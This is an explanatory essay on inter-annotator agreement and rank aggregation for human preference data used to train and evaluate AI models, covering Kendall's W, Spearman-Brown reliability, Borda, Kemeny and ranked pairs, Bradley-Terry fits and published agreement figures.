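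A group's overall W also doesn't show whether one annotator disagrees with the rest. Legendre, an ecologist, treated four mite species as "judges" that ranked ten sites by how common each species was there. W was 0.44, and the overall agreement was statistically significant. But one species had an average correlation of −0.17 with the other three, while each of the other species averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. Legendre tests each judge separately by shuffling that judge's ranks many times and checking whether W tends to fall. Among the three colleagues, annotators 1 and 2 each have an average rho of 0.4 with the other two, and annotator 3 has an average of −0.2. If annotator 3's average stayed negative over many prompts, the organisers should find out what standard that person was using.

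An annotator who ties C and D for third place gives each a rank of 3.5, the average of 3 and 4. If all three colleagues ranked A first, B second and C and D as tied, they would agree perfectly, but the formula above would give a W of 0.9. The standard correction for ties reduces the denominator, which brings W back to 1. *KendallW*, a function for the R statistics language, leaves this correction off by default but prints a warning if the data contain ties. If judgements are missing, the function switches to a version of W based on the average rho between pairs of annotators.

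| Measure | Best suited to | Ties | Missing judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Pairwise choices, as a first look | A third option, or left out | Uses items that both people judged |
| Cohen's kappa | Pairwise choices by the same two people | A third option | Uses items that both people judged |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Choices or ratings by any number of people | A third option, or equal ratings | Handles them directly |
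| Gwet's AC1 | Choices where one answer dominates | A third option | Has versions that handle them |
| Spearman's rho | Two complete rankings | Shared ranks | Needs complete rankings |
| Kendall's tau | Two complete rankings, read as pairs | Needs an adjusted version, tau-b | Needs complete rankings |
| Kendall's W | Three or more complete rankings | Needs a correction | Needs a generalised version |

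### From one annotator to an average

All these measures describe agreement between individuals, but a developer who averages three people's rankings wants to know how closely that average would match the average from three other people in the same pool. This is called the reliability of the average, or k-rater reliability for k annotators. It is higher than the agreement between individuals because averaging partly cancels their personal quirks.

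The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the size of the improvement. Its derivation assumes that each annotator's score for a response is the sum of a part common to everyone in the pool and a personal deviation unrelated to anyone else's. The scale is set so that one annotator's scores have a variance of 1. If two annotators' scores have a correlation of r, the common part has a variance of r, since it is all they share, and the personal part has the remaining 1 − r.

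Now average k annotators. The common part stays the same, and the variance of the personal part shrinks to (1 − r)/k, so the average has a variance of r + (1 − r)/k. A second group of k people has an average with the same variance, and the two averages share only the common part, with its variance of r. Their correlation is therefore

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Correlation between two annotators | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
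|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

If the colleagues' average rho over many prompts were 0.2, the average ranking by three of them would have a reliability of only 0.43, and it would take 16 people to reach 0.8. Improving the instructions might take less work than adding annotators, since raising the average rho to 0.4 would make a ranking by three people more reliable than one by five people at 0.2.

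Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the effect of averaging by repeating an older experiment twice. In the original dataset, WordSim-353, 13 people rated how similar the words were in each of 353 pairs. Wong and Paritosh collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. They took k ratings per pair at random from each set, averaged them, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two sets of averages agreed.

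The reliability was 0.574 with one rating from each set and 0.940 with the mean of 13. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a nearly identical 0.946 from the single-rating figure. Wong and Paritosh also found that the formula predicted the measured results well when they gave it only two ratings per word pair. A developer can therefore estimate the reliability of a larger group from a small trial if the trial covers enough items and the extra people come from the same pool.

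They recommend reporting both figures, because agreement between individuals describes the judging process and k-rater reliability describes the averaged data that people use. Low agreement between individuals doesn't make their average useless. But the rise to 0.940 came from 13 ratings per item, and in-house groups often have only three annotators. The formula puts the reliability of a three-annotator average at 0.80, starting from 0.574 for a single annotator.

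Responses to a single prompt may also be harder to tell apart than word pairs, which range from near-synonyms to unrelated words. If four responses are almost equally good, little of the variation comes from the common part and r is low, however careful the annotators are. The same three colleagues could be reliable when comparing a strong model with a weak one but unreliable when comparing two versions of the strong model. The formula also applies only when any new annotators come from the same pool, so it can't be used to estimate cross-group reliability.

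### What a majority vote gains

For pairwise choices, developers often take a majority vote instead of an average. Wong and Paritosh knew of no coefficient for the reliability of a majority vote. But if each pair has a right answer and the annotators make their errors independently, one can calculate how often the majority will be right.

Suppose every annotator has the same probability a of choosing correctly. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

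p = a² + (1 − a)².

Gwet uses a more general version of this equation, in which the two annotators can differ in accuracy. If they are equally accurate, solving for a gives (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2. With 73% agreement, the square root is about 0.68, so each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right (probability a³ = 0.59) or exactly two are (probability 3a²(1 − a) = 0.34), which totals 93%. A majority of five is right 97% of the time.

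The equation has a second solution, in which each annotator is right only 16% of the time. These annotators would also agree on 73% of pairs, because they would usually be wrong together, and a majority of three would be right 7% of the time. This could happen with response A if most readers are persuaded by a fluent answer with an invented court case. The agreement rate is the same in both situations, so the 84% depends on assuming that annotators are right more often than not.

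OpenAI's summary data fit the calculation fairly well. A single contractor agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If contractors and researchers were all equally accurate and made independent errors, the majority vote of three contractors should have agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, and the actual figure was 77%. This doesn't establish that the contractors judged summaries well, because the calculation works equally well if the "right" answer is just the one that people in this pool usually give.

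### When annotators share their errors

Independent errors are a strong assumption for colleagues who have the same training, read the same instructions and talk to each other every day. Even strangers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

Suppose k annotators make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of one annotator. With independent errors, it would be 1/k times. The group therefore reduces error only as much as

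k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent annotators would. Five annotators with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth 5/2.2, or about 2.3. Adding more people can never raise this above 1/r, which is 3.3 in this case.

The r in this formula is the correlation between errors, whereas in the Spearman-Brown formula it is the correlation between judgements. Two annotators' judgements may correlate because both noticed the same strengths or because both made the same mistakes. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a trusted answer for each item, which is rarely available for preferences.

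Researchers have therefore studied shared errors mostly in AI judges, on tasks that many people have already answered. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most common among 100 people counted as correct. The models came from seven families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation where the same models made independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91% of the time.

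*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, found an error correlation of 0.36 among 21 AI judge configurations, so together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family added more than another judge from a family already on the panel. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, which shows that correlated errors don't always remove the benefit of using a group.

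The number of effective votes also depends on the goal. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a panel of 32 models on three language tasks. By Kohli's measure, which counts each answer as right or wrong, the panel was worth about two votes. For reproducing how a large group of people had split between the possible answers, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise this only to 2.4–4.0.

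These figures don't transfer directly to people. Kohli gives higher effective counts, between 4.0 and 5.8, for human annotators on the same kinds of task. But in-house groups are likely to share more habits than a large and varied crowd, so three colleagues may be worth noticeably fewer than three independent people.

### Shared bias can raise measured reliability

A shared bias can make annotators look more reliable. Suppose 30% of the variation in each annotator's scores comes from the quality of the responses, 30% from a taste the whole office shares, such as a preference for long and confident answers, and 40% from personal deviations. If these three parts are unrelated, two annotators' scores have a correlation of 0.6, because both quality and the shared taste make them agree.

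| Annotators averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Averaging removes personal deviations, so both columns rise at first. But reliability approaches 1 while the correlation with quality levels off at 0.71, because averaging doesn't remove the bias from the annotators' shared taste. If that shared taste disappeared and nothing else changed, the correlation between two annotators would fall from 0.60 to 0.43, even though each annotator's correlation with quality would rise from 0.55 to 0.65.

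### Comparing annotators with their own average

Researchers sometimes try to support an average by showing that each annotator agrees closely with it. *LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of how well AI models recreate long webpages. Three annotators rated 100 of the models' pages from 0 to 10. The correlations between pairs of annotators were 0.793, 0.779 and 0.849, or about 0.81 on average. Each annotator's correlation with the average of all three was higher, at 0.920, 0.945 and 0.935. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that averaging suppresses individual noise and gives a more stable reference.

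The rise is a matter of arithmetic, because each annotator's own scores make up a third of the average. If the three annotators' scores have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of r, each person's correlation with the average is

√((1 + 2r)/3).

With r = 0.81, this gives 0.93, almost exactly what Zhao and colleagues found. With r = 0, it gives 0.58, so three people who scored the webpages at random would each appear to agree moderately well with the average of their three scores. These correlations are therefore not evidence of the quality of the ratings.

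A fairer check compares each annotator with the average of the other two. Assuming equal variances, the published correlations imply values between about 0.82 and 0.87. Zhao and colleagues could have estimated the reliability of the three-person average by putting the 0.81 into the Spearman-Brown formula, which also gives 0.93. The two calculations agree here because the annotators' ratings were strongly correlated. If three people scored at random, the Spearman-Brown figure would be 0, but each person's correlation with the average would still be 0.58.

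## What averaging rankings does, and the alternatives

Averaging the three colleagues' rankings of responses A, B, C and D puts B first, with a mean rank of 1.67, ahead of A (2.00), C (2.67) and D (3.67). But annotators 1 and 2 both rank A first, so A would beat each of the other responses by two to one in a head-to-head vote.

The methods disagree because a vote counts only which response an annotator places higher, while a mean rank also reflects how many places higher. Annotators 1 and 2 each put A one place above B, but Annotator 3 puts A three places below B, which outweighs the other two rankings in the mean.

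The gap of three places exists only because the developer included C and D. Without them, the mean ranks are 1.33 for A and 1.67 for B, so averaging puts A first. If only D is removed, A and B tie at 1.67. The result changes even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B, and none placed C or D above B.

Whether C and D should affect the result depends on what they are. If they are separate answers of mediocre quality, ranking A below both suggests that annotator 3 has a serious objection to it, such as the invented court case. If they are clumsier paraphrases of B, the developer has only two distinct answers to choose from, and averaging counts annotator 3's preference for B over A three times.

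Majority votes have a different problem, because they can conflict even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a circle, so any ranking contradicts at least one of them. Averaging gives all three responses a mean rank of 2. This tie is fair, because each response came first once, second once and third once.

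### Borda, Condorcet and Kemeny

Sorting responses by mean rank gives the same order as a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda presented to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. Under the Borda count, each annotator gives K − 1 points to the first of K responses, K − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. As Young (1994) explains in *Optimal Group Decisions*, these points equal the number of responses that the annotator ranked lower, so a response's total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all annotators. With m annotators,

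mean rank = K − (Borda points) / m.

Among the three colleagues, B wins 7 of its 9 comparisons and A wins 6. B's mean rank is therefore 4 − 7/3 = 1.67.

According to *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (2015), the statistician Maurice Kendall proposed ranking items by their mean rank in 1938 because he saw finding a consensus as an estimation problem. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) shows that averaging is the least-squares solution to this problem. If the annotators put a response at positions r₁, r₂, …, its least-squares score s minimizes the sum of (rᵢ − s)². The derivative of this sum with respect to s is −2 times the sum of (rᵢ − s), which is zero when s is the mean of the positions.

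Without ties, sorting by mean rank also gives the complete ranking with the smallest total squared difference from the annotators' positions. For the three colleagues, that total is 10 for the order B, A, C, D and 12 for A, B, C, D. The ranking with the smallest total also has the highest average Spearman's rho with the annotators' rankings. Cook and Seiford (1982), in *On the Borda-Kendall Consensus Method for Priority Ranking Problems*, found that sorting by mean rank may not minimize the squared differences when ties are allowed.

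Borda's colleague, the Marquis de Condorcet, thought the method was wrong. He argued that an option should come first if a majority prefers it to each of the others, a principle now called Condorcet's criterion. In his example, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Paul comes first 39 times and second 31 times, while Peter comes first 31 times and second 39 times. Each of them comes last 11 times, so any system that awards more points for first place than for second elects Paul. But 41 voters prefer Peter to Paul, and 60 prefer Peter to Jack. Condorcet objected that Borda used comparisons with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul.

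In 1959, John Kemeny measured the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs they put in opposite orders. His rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the annotators' rankings. The ranking A, B, C, D matches annotators 1 and 2 and differs from annotator 3 on three pairs, for a total of 3. The ranking B, A, C, D has a total of 4, because it differs from annotators 1 and 2 on one pair each and from annotator 3 on two. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first. The rule finds the ranking with the highest average Kendall's tau, so choosing between averaging and Kemeny's rule also means choosing between rho and tau.

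A majority winner always comes first under Kemeny's rule. If it were ranked lower, it would sit directly below some other response, and swapping the two would produce a ranking that agrees with more of the annotators' comparisons, so the original ranking couldn't have been the closest.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings can avoid Condorcet's complaint entirely. Suppose a rule must turn every possible set of rankings of three or more responses into a group ranking, put X above Y whenever every annotator does, and order X and Y using only the annotators' orderings of those two. The only rules that meet these conditions copy the same annotator's ranking every time, which amounts to appointing a single expert.

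Kemeny's rule still depends less on which other responses were shown than averaging does. Young points out that removing responses from the bottom or top of Kemeny's ranking never changes the order of the rest. In one of Young's examples, 100 voters rank three options, and the Borda order is b, a, c. Adding three options that each lose by majority to all the original ones reverses the Borda order of the original three to c, a, b, while Kemeny's rule gives a, b, c in both cases.

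### Which rule gives the best estimate

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) separates two reasons for combining rankings. One is to find a compromise among people who want different things. The other is to recover the true ranking when some options really are better than others and each person's ranking is an imperfect reading of the truth. Only in the second case can one rule give a better estimate than another, and which rule is best depends on the kind of errors people make.

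Condorcet assumed that each person orders any given pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and that all these judgements are independent. If a proposed true ranking agrees with s of the M pairwise judgements, the probability of the data is proportional to

pˢ(1 − p)^(M − s).

The most likely ranking is Kemeny's, the one that agrees with the most judgements. The three colleagues made 18 pairwise judgements. The ranking A, B, C, D agrees with 15 of them and B, A, C, D agrees with 14, so the first is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second, where p is the probability that an annotator judges a pair correctly. If annotators are right 80% of the time, the first is four times as likely.

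However, the response at the top of the most likely ranking isn't always the one most likely to be best. To find out whether A or B is more likely to be best, one adds up the likelihoods of all the rankings with A on top and compares the total with the one for B. For the three colleagues, B is more likely to be best if annotators order pairs correctly less than about 60% of the time, and A is above that. This fits a general result in Young's *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), which Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) summarise in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*. When judgements are noisy enough, the Borda winner is the option most likely to be best, while Kemeny's ranking is the most likely complete order at any noise level. Under this model, averaging therefore makes most sense when annotators are barely better than chance.

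Conitzer and Sandholm also describe a kind of error under which the Borda winner is the best estimate for any number of annotators. An annotator is half as likely to put the truly best response second as first, half as likely again to put it third, and so on. With four responses, the probabilities are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. If A is best, the probability of the positions the three colleagues gave it is proportional to 8 × 8 × 1 = 64. If B is best, the figure is 4 × 4 × 8 = 128, so B is twice as likely to be the best response.

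They prove that every rule that awards fixed points for positions is likewise the best estimate under some error model. The existence of such a model is therefore a weak argument for a rule unless the model resembles the mistakes that annotators actually make.

Neither model fits the invented court case very well. If A is the best response, Condorcet's model treats annotator 3's ranking as three separate mistakes that all happen to involve A, but one reader who checks one citation could easily move A past three responses at once. If annotators 1 and 2 both missed the citation, their errors weren't independent, so the developer shouldn't conclude from either calculation that A is best.

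### The case for and against averaging

The best argument for averaging is that it uses every position in each ranking. In an example from Young, 21 people rank three options, and a gets 8 first places, b gets 7 and c gets 6. But almost everyone who doesn't put c first puts it second, and c beats both a and b head to head by 13 votes to 8. The Borda count puts c first, with 26 points to 21 for b and 16 for a, while counting only first places puts it last.

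Rankings also remove differences in leniency and in how much of a scale people use, because every annotator assigns the same set of positions. If annotators instead rate responses from 1 to 5, someone who uses the whole range has more influence on the average than a colleague who gives only 3s and 4s.

Mean ranks are also easy to calculate, whereas finding Kemeny's ranking can take impractically long when there are many options. *What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on combining benchmark results, uses the Borda count instead, citing a proof that the resulting ranking's total disagreement with the input rankings is never more than five times the minimum. But computing time is a poor reason for an in-house group to avoid Kemeny's rule, because a computer can quickly check every possible order of a few responses. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and nine have 362,880.

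A more serious argument is that averaging favours compromise, whereas Kemeny's rule can follow the larger of two camps and largely ignore the smaller. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) studies a variant that squares Kemeny's distances before adding them. In simulations with two clusters of voters, Kemeny's ranking fell inside the larger cluster, while the squared version fell between the two, closer to the larger. The researchers also measured how far each result was from the group of voters who disagreed with it most, for groups of different sizes. The squared version came closer on average for groups smaller than about 80% of the total. Kemeny's rule came closer for groups that included nearly all voters, but by a negligible amount.

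For the three colleagues, the squared version gives the ranking B, A, C, D, as averaging does. Young objects that squaring gives extra weight to whoever disagrees most with the rest. This objection is strong if annotator 3 misread the prompt, but weak if annotator 3 has the same preferences as a third of the users.

Averaging rankings may favor bland responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of voting theory in AI training, that the Borda count favors responses that nobody strongly objects to over ones that divide people. This may suit a team choosing a safe default reply, but probably not one looking for the best opening line of a story.

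Averaging also assumes that all steps between positions are equal. Annotator 3 may have put A last while finding the four responses almost indistinguishable, but A still loses three places. If the gap in points between first and second place were larger than the gap between second and fourth, A would beat B, but the rankings contain no information about which gaps are right.

Finally, near-duplicates can change the winner, as they do if C and D are paraphrases of B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger with language models, because repeated runs tend to produce a few basic answers in many wordings. The number of copies reflects how the developer drew the sample, not what anyone prefers. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity. In a small round, it is simpler to read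 the responses first and remove the duplicates.

### Ranked pairs in OpenAssistant

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that did not average its volunteers' rankings. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations for training an AI assistant. Most of the replies came from people, not models. Several volunteers independently ranked the replies to the same message by dragging them into order, and could also mark all of them as factually incorrect. Under the guidelines, factual accuracy and helpfulness came first, and an admission of not knowing the answer belonged below correct replies but above incorrect ones.

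The project merged the rankings using a variant of ranked pairs, a method Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987 in a paper about near-duplicate candidates. It works as follows for the three colleagues.

1. Count the votes for each pair. B beats C, B beats D and C beats D by three votes to none. A beats B, A beats C and A beats D by two votes to one.
2. Sort the winning preferences by strength, so the three unanimous ones come first.
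3. Add them one at a time to a diagram, drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser. Skip any arrow that would complete a circle. Here the first three arrows give B, C, D, the other three place A above them all, and no circle appears.
4. Take out the response that no arrow points to and put it first. Repeat with the rest. This gives A, B, C, D.

The method is useful when majorities do form a circle. In an example from Condorcet's 1785 essay, 60 voters prefer a to b by 33 to 27, b to c by 42 to 18, and c to a by 35 to 25. Ranked pairs works from the largest majority to the smallest, so it adds b over c and then c over a. It skips a over b because that would complete the circle, and the result is b, c, a. Kemeny's rule gives the same order. The Borda count also puts b first but gives b, a, c.

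Small groups benefit less from this method than Condorcet's 60 voters, because their majorities can take only a few sizes. When three annotators rank without ties, every majority is either 3–0 or 2–1. In the three-way circle described earlier, all the majorities are 2–1, so the result could be A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B, depending on the order in which the software adds the pairs. A program that prints only one of these makes a perfect tie look like a ranking, so the organisers should record where the method had to break a tie.

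Merging also discards the strength of each preference. A final order of A, B, C, D is the same whether A beat B by two votes to one or three to none. Kilcher and colleagues released a single merged rank for each reply, which is convenient for training but doesn't show how much the volunteers disagreed.

### Pooling pairs is also averaging

A developer can instead split every ranking into pairs, pool the pairs, and fit a score to each response with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that reward models use. This often gives the same order as averaging.

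The three colleagues supply 18 comparisons. With A's score fixed at 0 and the others free to take any value, the best fit gives B a score of about 0.4, C about −0.8 and D about −2.3. The model therefore ranks B first and gives it a 61% chance of beating A, although only one of the three colleagues preferred B to A.

This happens because the best fit matches each response's total wins, not its result against each opponent. Two-thirds of the annotators preferred A to each of the other three responses, which adds up to an average of 2 wins per annotator. The fitted model predicts 0.39 wins for A against B, 0.70 against C and 0.91 against D, which also adds up to 2. It underestimates A's result against B and overestimates its results against C and D. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, and the predicted totals equal the real ones, so sorting by score gives the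 same order as sorting by total wins, which is the Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues prove in general that the Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by Borda score if the true share of people who prefer each response is known for every pair and each response can have any score. They trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The Borda score depends on which responses are compared, so near-duplicates cause the same problem as before. A developer who trains on pooled pairs from several annotators is therefore implicitly averaging their rankings, often without having decided to.

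Real reward models meet these conditions only loosely. Most prompts have judgements from only one annotator, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT project, so nobody knows what share of people would prefer each response. Any averaging across people then has to combine judgements on different but similar prompts. There may also be no best-fitting scores. If everyone prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always improves the fit.

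A reward model also can't score each response independently, because it calculates all scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, a model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. No standard voting rule would allow this. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. These proofs show that such a reversal is possible, but they don't show that it is common.

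Preparing the data differently can change the winner too. Many projects reduce each pair to a single label by majority vote before training. With full data and free scores, the model then orders responses by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). A wins three contests, B two, C one and D none, so A comes first. The same 18 judgements therefore put B first if the developer pools them directly and A first if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair. Developers can also keep the split as a weighted or soft label.

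### Weighting annotators by reliability

All the rules so far count annotators equally. Annotators known to be more accurate should get more weight, but the others should still get some. When there is a right answer and errors are independent, the best weight for a person who is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). In an example from Young, two members of a five-person committee are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, so each of the first two should get about 5.4 times as much weight as each of the others. If the two more accurate members disagree, the majority of the other three decides the outcome.

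Developers rarely know these probabilities. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate them. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "popularity contest for labels". The method uses the annotators' votes to estimate the right answers, then estimates each annotator's accuracy from how well their votes match those answers. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the annotators who matched better, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much.

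Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, adapted the idea to rankings. They assume that every pair has a true order and that each annotator reverses it with some personal probability. Their method estimates that probability and uses measured features of the items to help predict the true order. In one version, the probability of a reversal varies from pair to pair, so an annotator can be reliable on some kinds of items and unreliable on others.

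These methods can wrongly treat a consistent minority as careless. Suppose three annotators each judge 100 pairs. All three agree on 55, annotator 3 is the lone dissenter on 35, and each of the others is the lone dissenter on 5. A simple version of the Dawid-Skene method, with one accuracy figure per person, estimates that annotators 1 and 2 are right about 95% of the time and annotator 3 about 61%, so annotator 3 gets about a sixth of the weight of either colleague. But if all 35 disagreements arose because only annotator 3 checked the facts, the method has given the least weight to the most careful annotator.

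With three annotators, the weights in this example don't change any pairwise result. If annotators 1 and 2 agree, they win with or without weights, and if they disagree, annotator 3 still decides. Weights can overturn a simple majority of three only if one person's weight exceeds the other two combined, in which case that person alone decides every result. Weights have more effect on mean ranks. In the four-response example, reducing annotator 3's weight to a sixth moves A ahead of B, which is the wrong order if A contains the invented court case.

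Braylan and colleagues warn that combining labels suits objective tasks better than subjective ones, where several different answers may be worth keeping. They also find that adding some items with trusted answers generally helps. Check items with planted false citations would show whether annotator 3 was careful, but they can't resolve a difference in taste, so for ordinary preferences it is safer to weight the annotators equally and report their disagreement.

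### When annotators rank different responses

Mean ranks are comparable only if everyone ranks the same set of responses, or at least sets of similar size and quality. Otherwise, they can mislead even when nobody disagrees. Suppose one annotator ranks A, B and C in that order, and another ranks C, D and E in that order. B, C and D all get a mean rank of 2, even though the first annotator preferred B to C and the second preferred C to D.

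| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Annotator 2 | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean rank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

If annotator 1 ranks responses A, B, C and annotator 2 ranks C, D, E, then B, C and D have the same mean rank, even though the annotators placed B above C and C above D. Ranked pairs recovers the order A, B, C, D, E because it uses the pairwise preferences rather than the positions in each list. A Bradley-Terry fit can also adjust for the strength of the responses each one was compared with. Both methods need the annotators' lists to overlap. If annotator 2 had ranked D, E and F instead, there would be no way to determine how those responses compare with A, B and C. In a small round, the simplest solution is for every annotator to rank every response. If this is too much work, the organisers should give each annotator a balanced mix of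 responses, with some overlap between lists.

Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, compared six systems that summarised the findings of several medical studies. Five annotators saw pairs of summaries and chose the one that better matched a summary written by people, or neither. Four annotators each judged 100 pairs, the fifth judged 50, and each had a different sample. For each annotator, the researchers ranked the systems by the number of times the annotator preferred their summaries. They then combined the five rankings by Borda count.

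A system's points in such a scheme depend partly on how often it appeared in an annotator's sample and which systems it faced. The Borda count also gave the annotator with 50 judgements the same weight as those with 100.

To see how stable the combined order was, Wang and colleagues resampled each annotator's judgements with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the ranking each time. The new rankings had a mean Spearman's rho of 0.716 with the original (standard deviation 0.197). For six systems, a rho of about 0.71 could mean that the first and third systems swapped places and so did the fourth and fifth. About 450 judgements were therefore enough to give a rough order but not to settle every position.

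The resampling kept the same five annotators, so the figure of 0.716 shows only how much the result depended on which comparisons they judged. Using five other annotators could have changed the result further.

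## The agreement that projects report

Few projects recruit a second group of annotators to check the first. Most report how well their existing annotators agreed with each other, and the published figures range from 0.17 to 0.95. Much of that range comes from the use of different measures on very different tasks, more than from how careful or like-minded the annotators were.

### Six colleagues and 120 pairs of answers

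*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (November 2026) gives one of the fuller accounts. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro needed human verdicts to test six AI judges. They had all six models answer each of 20 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 15 comparisons per prompt, so they arranged the answers in a ring and compared only adjacent ones, which took six.

Six colleagues judged all 120 pairs as unpaid volunteers. They could call a tie, and they didn't know which models had written the answers or what the study was comparing. One colleague agreed with the other five less than those five agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers left that person out. Krippendorff's alpha for the remaining five was 0.47.

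In 63% of the cases where two annotators disagreed, one had picked a winner and the other had called a tie. When both picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68. The researchers didn't ask annotators to explain their ties because they thought written reasons were too much to ask of volunteers.

The alpha of 0.68 overstates how much the annotators agreed beyond chance. The researchers calculated it by recording each verdict as the name of the preferred model. Because the study had six models, two verdicts picked at random rarely name the same one, so the calculation assumes low chance agreement. But an annotator looking at one pair has only two models to choose from, so chance agreement is higher than that.

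The other published figures suggest that the kappa used the same coding and that 0.56 is the share of verdicts that matched. If so, two annotators differed on 44% of pairs. On 28% of all pairs, one called a tie and the other picked a winner, and on 16% they picked opposite winners. The annotators called ties 23% of the time, which implies that both called a tie on about 9% of pairs. Both therefore picked a winner on about 63% of pairs, and they picked the same one on 47%. When both picked a winner, they agreed about three-quarters of the time, which is close to the 73% among InstructGPT's contractors and corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5 for a choice between two options.

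Leaving out the sixth colleague made little difference. Agreement averaged 0.56 over the 10 pairs of annotators without the sixth colleague and 0.49 over the five pairs with them. Including them would have given an average of 0.54 over all 15 pairs and lowered alpha from 0.47 to about 0.44. On the comparisons where judge and annotator both picked a winner, the same AI judge came first with or without the sixth colleague, although the order in the middle changed.

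In a smaller group, excluding one annotator can greatly change the reported agreement. Dropping annotator 3 from the three colleagues who ranked A, B, C and D raises their average rho from 0.2 to 1. A project that excludes someone should therefore publish the agreement with and without that person.

### Figures from other projects

Several other projects used scores instead of choices. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to how much the user knows, participants scored conversations for accuracy, clarity and satisfaction. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), annotators scored how well five models had interpreted excerpts of text. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), an AI judge scored some research reports, and five annotators then marked each of its scores as reasonable or unreasonable.

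The best-known older figures come from AI companies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers with those of its crowdworkers. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had three people judge each item for helpfulness or safety.

Academic groups have used a wider mix of annotators. In *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023), university volunteers and crowdworkers scored stories by GPT-3 and other early models. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (Li, Alshomary and Muresan, 2024), three contractors ranked a human expert's explanation against two by GPT-4. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), five of the paper's authors and ten hired experts split the scoring of Korean responses. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected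 choices from four crowdworkers for each pair of responses.

In the table, AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between the responses.

| Project | Year | Who judged | Task | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
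| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* | 2026 | Five colleagues, after excluding a sixth | 120 pairs, ties allowed | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |
| *Clarify User Expertise* | 2026 | Several participants per conversation | Scores from 1 to 5 | AC2 | 0.52–0.87 (mean 0.72) |
| *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | 2026 | Several annotators | Scores from 1 to 5 | ICC for one annotator | 0.49–0.55 |
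| *A Tale of Two Graphs* | 2026 | Five people with research experience | 254 AI scores, reasonable or not | AC1 | 0.95 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2024 | 16 crowdworkers, four per pair | 1,752 pairs, ties allowed | Match with the most common choice of the other three | 67% |
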